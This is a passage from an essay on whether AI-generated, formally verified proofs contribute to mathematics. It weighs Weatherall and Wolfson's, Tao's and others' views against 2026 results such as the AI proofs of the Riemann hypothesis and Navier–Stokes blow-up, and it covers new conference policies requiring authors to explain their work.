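They are probably right about where formal systems came from, but those systems could still have authority now. People designed thermometers to agree roughly with their sense of hot and cold, and now trust the thermometer when the two disagree. Similarly, an author whose proof fails in Lean usually looks for a mistake in the proof or its translation before questioning Lean's logic.

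### Theorems nobody wants

Weatherall and Wolfson call a proof formally correct if somebody could formalise it. They say it has "epistemic value" if it is well suited to what mathematicians want proofs to do, which includes more than justifying a theorem. They argue that a proof can be formally correct and still have no epistemic value.

A correct proof may not be a contribution if the theorem doesn't interest anyone. Goedecke (2026), in *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise*, invents the "Goedecke set", which contains all natural numbers whose digits add up to a prime. The set is infinite because it contains 2, 20, 200 and so on, whose digits add up to 2. This proof is complete and Lean would accept a formal version, but no mathematician needed the result. A computer could produce millions of similar theorems by changing "prime" to "square" or "multiple of 7".

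Weatherall and Wolfson are concerned with value for what mathematicians are actually trying to do, and nobody is trying to generate every sentence that the rules allow. They make this point because somebody could defend dull proofs with the same reasoning as the old joke that every number is interesting, since the smallest uninteresting number would be interesting for that reason.

People often can't tell in advance what will be interesting. Goedecke says it takes years or decades of work to find out which concepts matter, and McKay's sum, 196,883 + 1 = 196,884, could easily have been a coincidence. Somebody still has to choose what to work on, and a proof-checking kernel can't help them choose. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, complains that mathematicians keep asking what will happen to mathematics, as if they were spectators, and would rather they asked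 what they want to happen.

Weatherall and Wolfson's other reason is that the proof itself must help mathematicians understand the structures they study. They think a proof no human can understand contributes nothing to what mathematicians are doing. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) similarly calls theorems and proofs the "residue" of mathematical work and human understanding its product.

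This goes too far. Thanks to the Riemann release, Miller's primality test no longer depends on an unproved hypothesis, and that would be true even if nobody ever understood a line of the code. Weatherall and Wolfson allow in passing that just knowing a theorem is true can help people prove others. They could reconcile the two claims by crediting the theorem instead of the proof, since the 17-million-line and 76,000-line versions support exactly the same applications, none of which depends on how either argument goes. But somebody had to supply a correct proof before anyone could safely use the theorem, and mathematicians had been waiting for one since 1859. It would be more reasonable to say that such a proof contributes a theorem people can safely use, but doesn't contribute understanding.

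### Poincaré's homology spheres

Is correctness at least necessary for a contribution? Weatherall and Wolfson admit that they can't give an example of a widely accepted proof that no formal system could express, and they doubt one exists. They defend weaker claims instead.

Mathematicians don't have to work in any single formal system. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that ordinary arithmetic is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem means that nobody can formalise Gentzen's whole argument inside arithmetic, but logicians value it anyway. In the same period L. E. J. Brouwer wanted mathematicians to accept an existence proof only if it showed how to construct the object. Most ignored him, because following him would have meant giving up too much good mathematics.

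Mathematicians have usually accepted results without waiting for a formal proof. Weatherall and Wolfson add that formalising a controversial argument almost never settles a dispute about it. That was a fair description of the past, but in 2026 Lean proofs did much to persuade mathematicians of the Navier–Stokes result and the Riemann hypothesis.

Their most interesting evidence is a mistake by Henri Poincaré. His 1895 paper *Analysis Situs* founded algebraic topology, which uses algebra to study shapes, but it had so many errors that he wrote five supplements to it.

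Poincaré wanted a way to recognise the 3-sphere, which consists of all points at distance 1 from a centre in four-dimensional space, just as an ordinary sphere does in three. Every closed loop in the 3-sphere is the edge of some surface in it, and mathematicians call any closed three-dimensional space with this property a homology sphere. The surface of a doughnut lacks the property, because a loop that goes once around the hole isn't the edge of any part of that surface. In 1900 Poincaré stated as a theorem that every homology sphere can be stretched and bent into a 3-sphere, but he put off giving a proof.

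In 1904 Poincaré found a counterexample. Its easiest description, which other mathematicians found later, is a solid dodecahedron with each face glued to the opposite one after a tenth of a turn. In this space every loop is the edge of some surface. But some of these surfaces must have a handle, like the handle of a cup, and the loop at the edge of such a surface may be impossible to shrink to a point. Every loop in a 3-sphere shrinks to a point, so Poincaré asked whether a closed space in which every loop shrinks must be a 3-sphere.

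This became known as the Poincaré conjecture. Stephen Smale proved a version for five or more dimensions, and Michael Freedman proved the four-dimensional version. Thurston proposed a much broader classification of three-dimensional spaces. Grigori Perelman proved it in 2002 and 2003, which also settled the original conjecture. Weatherall and Wolfson count three Fields Medals for this work, plus a fourth medal and a million-dollar prize, both of which Perelman declined.

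Poincaré's mistake was fruitful, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. He had stated something false but had not yet given a false proof. If he had tried to write the proof out in full, he would have had to get from "every loop is the edge of a surface" to "every loop shrinks", and he might have found the counterexample sooner. The useful discovery was the counterexample, whose proof is correct. We also remember this error because it led to a discovery. Most errors don't, including the sign error that forced OpenAI to retract three papers in October.

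Frege's mistake is a better test, because he did write out formal proofs. He tried to derive arithmetic from a few logical axioms, but as his last volume was going to press, he learned from Bertrand Russell that the axioms contradicted one another. A proof could follow Frege's rules at every step and still justify nothing, because his system could prove any statement. Yet the failure prompted decades of work on the foundations of mathematics, including Russell's theory of types, a distant ancestor of Lean's type theory.

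Weatherall and Wolfson don't think an incorrect argument can justify a theorem on its own. They say mathematicians eventually need a correct argument, and that false starts are part of how they find one.

### Justification or value?

An obvious objection is that this changes the subject, since the Standard View is about when a proof justifies a theorem, and a proof can justify even a dull theorem. Weatherall and Wolfson answer that "proof" refers both to an activity and to the text it produces. They think the value lies in the activity, which includes choosing definitions, looking for counterexamples and comparing the result with others. This activity, they say, is also what gives mathematicians confidence in the text, and without it we cannot tell from the marks on the page whether an argument is correct.

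That account describes journal papers well, but it is wrong about formal proofs. Readers can trust a long argument in a journal partly because its author has spent years trying to break it. On 20 November 2026, Sutherland needed no information about how Claude and Alpöge had worked, because the marks and several kernels were enough.

A second objection is that defenders of the Standard View can accept everything Weatherall and Wolfson say about value. Avigad himself writes that the goals of mathematics go beyond true statements and that people ultimately look to it for understanding. He also points out that justification alone can't explain why mathematicians keep finding new proofs of old theorems. If they only wanted a reason to believe that there are infinitely many primes, they would not have needed Euler's proof, since they already had Euclid's.

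Weatherall and Wolfson reply that a Standard View this modest would explain very little about how mathematicians come to know things. It would claim only that the proofs they accept generally have formal counterparts, without explaining how anyone finds or assesses a proof. The disagreement is partly about what the name "Standard View" should mean. On what matters for AI, they and Avigad agree that many correct proofs could be produced without providing what mathematicians most want.

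### Text without readers

Weatherall and Wolfson do not object to computer proofs of theorems that people care about, provided people can read the proofs and learn from them. They worry about a system that does everything, from inventing definitions and posing conjectures to writing up the proofs in the style of a working mathematician. They think such a system would keep producing mathematics to the tastes of the people whose work it had learned from, whereas mathematicians' interests change as they learn more. Even if people kept correcting the system, in their view, it would produce its theorems for the wrong reasons. Its text would be "essentially sterile" and would contribute only through what human readers made of it.

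A reviewer of their article asked whether a well-written AI proof of a hard conjecture wouldn't be worth far more than the work of a lone genius who proved it and told nobody. They agreed, but said the AI proof's value comes from how its readers respond.

But this applies equally to human writing, since a copy of Euclid that nobody opens also contributes nothing. To show that AI text is different, Weatherall and Wolfson have to rely on the claim about wrong reasons, and it isn't clear why readers should mind the wrong reasons if the explanation is good.

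We can test the claim about readers on some of the AI results of 2026:

| Result | What people could use before they understood the proof | What came from work on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes blow-up with a force | Any proof that unforced flows stay smooth must use the absence of a force | A blow-up with a force as small as anyone likes |
| Faster method for 3SUM | Papers that assumed 3SUM was hard are no longer evidence that other problems are | A simpler and stronger result |
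| Riemann hypothesis | Miller's primality test needs no unproved hypothesis | A much shorter formal proof and partial guides to the argument |

The last column supports Weatherall and Wolfson, since new mathematics came from people who worked through the arguments, sometimes with AI. The middle column supports them only if using a theorem counts as engaging with its proof. But then a correct proof of any interesting theorem contributes as soon as people believe it. If using a theorem doesn't count, Weatherall and Wolfson have to say that the 3SUM proof contributed nothing on the day it overturned an assumption behind many papers.

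They have a stronger case about choosing questions, because people had posed every problem in the table. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, reports two proposals for testing more than the ability to answer questions. Gowers would look for theorems that AI has proved with methods that are new and surprising but seem natural in hindsight. The number theorist Peter Sarnak would give a system a deep conjecture about numbers, as Srinivasa Ramanujan stated it, with no access to existing theory. He expects it to fail, because people needed to build theories to prove the conjecture. Neither test has produced a result for the Riemann proof yet, because Claude had plenty of existing theory to draw on, and nobody can judge whether its theta lifts are natural until somebody explains them.

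Gamburd ranks proofs on a staircase according to how much of them a human mind has followed. He puts the turning point at the step where nobody understands why the theorem is true, regardless of how much computers did before that. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which took some ten thousand AI agents 88 hours, was one step short of the top. Shortly after its release, no one had publicly claimed to have read all 166 pages, though people presumably could. Gamburd predicted that proofs too tangled for anyone to grasp in a lifetime would follow before long, because AI systems are rewarded when a checker accepts a proof, whether or not it is legible.

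Lei and Ren worked through the Navier–Stokes argument within three months. A proof that is unreadable in its first form may also have a readable one. Ten weeks after OpenAI's paper, the Riemann archive looked very like the unreadable proof that Gamburd feared, but only for five days, until the 76,000-line version came out.

### When is a proof finished?

In *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao 2026), an essay based on his July lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao tries to say what mathematicians want from solving problems. He starts from the goal of solving as many as possible. That would reward wrong solutions, so he adds that somebody must verify them. A correct solution could still be incomprehensible, so its authors must also communicate it clearly. Even a clear proof does little for a subject if nobody takes it up, so other mathematicians must digest and accept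 it. Finally, it should become part of the standard theory that students learn.

For centuries mathematicians could treat the first of these stages as a proxy for the rest, because progress on one usually brought progress on the others. Tao expects AI to break this connection by producing proofs faster than people can deal with them. In August, a database of problems posed by Paul Erdős already had dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many of them had no expert vouching for the argument, and some of the people who submitted them said they weren't qualified to judge.

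Tao suggests that nobody should publish a result if its authors can't give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He would regard a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even if a proof assistant has verified it. By that standard, the Riemann proof was incomplete in November, since Alpöge had not mastered large parts of it.

It is odd to call an argument with no missing steps "incomplete". The rule also works badly if publishing means making something public, because Rubinstein and others could not begin to explain the archive until Alpöge had released it. It makes more sense as a rule for journals. Gamburd observes that publication used to do three things at once: announce a result, identify who had contributed to it and demonstrate that they understood it. Contributors can now announce a result on a website within minutes, and a journal can wait to publish it until they have shown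 that they understand it.

Tao proposed his rule three months before the Riemann announcement. The timing matters because a standard that mathematicians adopted only after being beaten to a proof would look like an excuse. In *Beyond the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) recalls urging mathematicians in April to say in advance whatever they would want to say when an AI lab proved the hypothesis.

Not everyone thinks the human part deserves this protection. András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that people should preserve their ability to understand mathematics, but shouldn't preserve unsolved problems just to protect a familiar way of working. For him, the aim is to add to public knowledge and understanding, whoever or whatever makes the discovery. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, sees no good reason to let a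 machine prove "Lemma 3.2" but not "Theorem A". When an AI argument looks promising, he asks two or three other models to find faults in it, then reads it critically himself. This would satisfy Tao's rule if he could then explain the whole argument.

### Authors who can explain their work

Journals faced an earlier form of this problem with Hales's computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture. The *Annals of Mathematics* decided to consider such papers only for exceptionally important theorems. Referees would check the human part in the usual way. For the computer part, they would examine how the authors had guarded against error, without necessarily checking every line. These conditions assume a human part in which the authors reduce the problem to one that a computer can handle. Hales's proof had one, as did Appel and Haken's, but the Riemann release had only a four-page note.

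The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, has gone further for its 2027 meeting. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says the reason is that people can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding them or why anyone studies them. The organisers feared they would get many papers and talks by speakers who couldn't answer basic questions about their own work.

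STOC's *Call for Papers* limits each person to five submissions and requires every listed author to be human. Authors may use AI but must disclose any substantial use. They must also record a 20-to-30-minute talk. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the talk should cover the context, key ideas and main technical difficulties, and an author must give it in person and be visible on screen. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits, so a correct proof is no longer enough to get a paper accepted at STOC.

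Despite the limit, STOC lists 1,665 papers. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600, and the two previous meetings each drew about 800. The rules don't require committee members to watch any of the videos. If each talk lasts 25 minutes, the videos run to almost 700 hours. Divided among the committee's 99 members, that is about seven hours each.

A recorded talk is also fairly weak evidence of understanding. Authors may use AI to organise the presentation, and someone could read out a script they had barely understood. The committee would learn more from ten minutes of questions the speaker hadn't seen, though that would be hard to arrange for 1,665 papers. The requirement also concerns the authors more than the proof. An author might give a very clear talk on a dull proof that checks 600 cases, and the proof would still give no reason why all the cases pass.

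The requirement for human authors has more support, but some mathematicians object to it. The Leiden Declaration, which mathematicians published in June and the International Mathematical Union endorsed, states that credit and responsibility should stay with people. Harris (2026), in *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, reports that Gowers and Hales declined to sign partly because of this passage. Both think an AI was the real author of the counterexample to Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. Gowers adds that if an AI finds a problem, solves it and formalises the solution, a human has nothing left to take credit or responsibility for.

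Harris replies that authorship is a social convention, so mathematicians have to settle the question politically. He thinks an author must intend to be one. If a pile of blocks fell over and happened to spell out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, nobody would call the blocks its author. But Claude's output wasn't an accident, and part of the disagreement is whether Claude has intentions. A conference can avoid the issue by separating credit from responsibility. It can record that an AI found the proof and still require a person to answer questions about it.

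### Paying for explanations

If mathematicians want understanding, they could reward it directly. Almost five thousand of them, including 25 Fields medallists, signed a declaration, quoted by Goedecke, that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. On 5 September, three days before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, Tao proposed that AI companies compete to be the first to announce a new mathematical insight instead of a solution.

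A large AI company may be willing to pay mathematicians to read AI-generated papers. In October a Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), described an offer of $5 million for this work, and put it at about $7,000 a paper, or roughly a week of an expert's time. The user didn't name the company, but the figures would fit the 722 papers that OpenAI released that month. At seven working days each, one person would need about 22 years to read those papers.

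*Plausibly Factoring Conjectures*, a forum post on ways to reward progress on conjectures, mentions an earlier proposal for a market in which mathematicians would earn a currency called MathBucks for explaining intermediate steps as well as for proving theorems. One attraction is that this would spread the reward, whereas a single large prize for a theorem might all go to whoever added the last easy step. But there is no equivalent of a proof-checking kernel for deciding whether an explanation deserves payment, and AI systems could write thousands of explanations in a day if each one earned money.

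In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) would judge a paper by what remains after subtracting everything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if the author had done it by hand. What remains might be the choice of problem, a decisive observation or a new concept. A hiring committee that followed this rule would have to keep track of what the tools could do, and the same thesis would count for less each year as they improved. The rule may also undermine Tao's wish to give more credit for exposition, refereeing and textbooks, because once AI can write good explanations, Guo would subtract those too, however useful they were to readers.

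Asking readers which explanation they liked best may reward writing that hides where a proof is difficult. Tao warns that AI writing can be too slick, making hard steps look as easy as routine ones. Human authors tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apology, which help readers see where to slow down. Tao reproduces a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he covered in frustrated notes when he was younger. A panel scoring for clarity might well have given that page low marks, but Tao says that fighting through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought.

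A fairer test would measure what readers can do afterwards. For example, an examiner could ask number theorists who have read an account of the Riemann proof which steps would fail for a Dedekind zeta function. But whoever marks the test has to know the answer, and nobody knew it in early December 2026.
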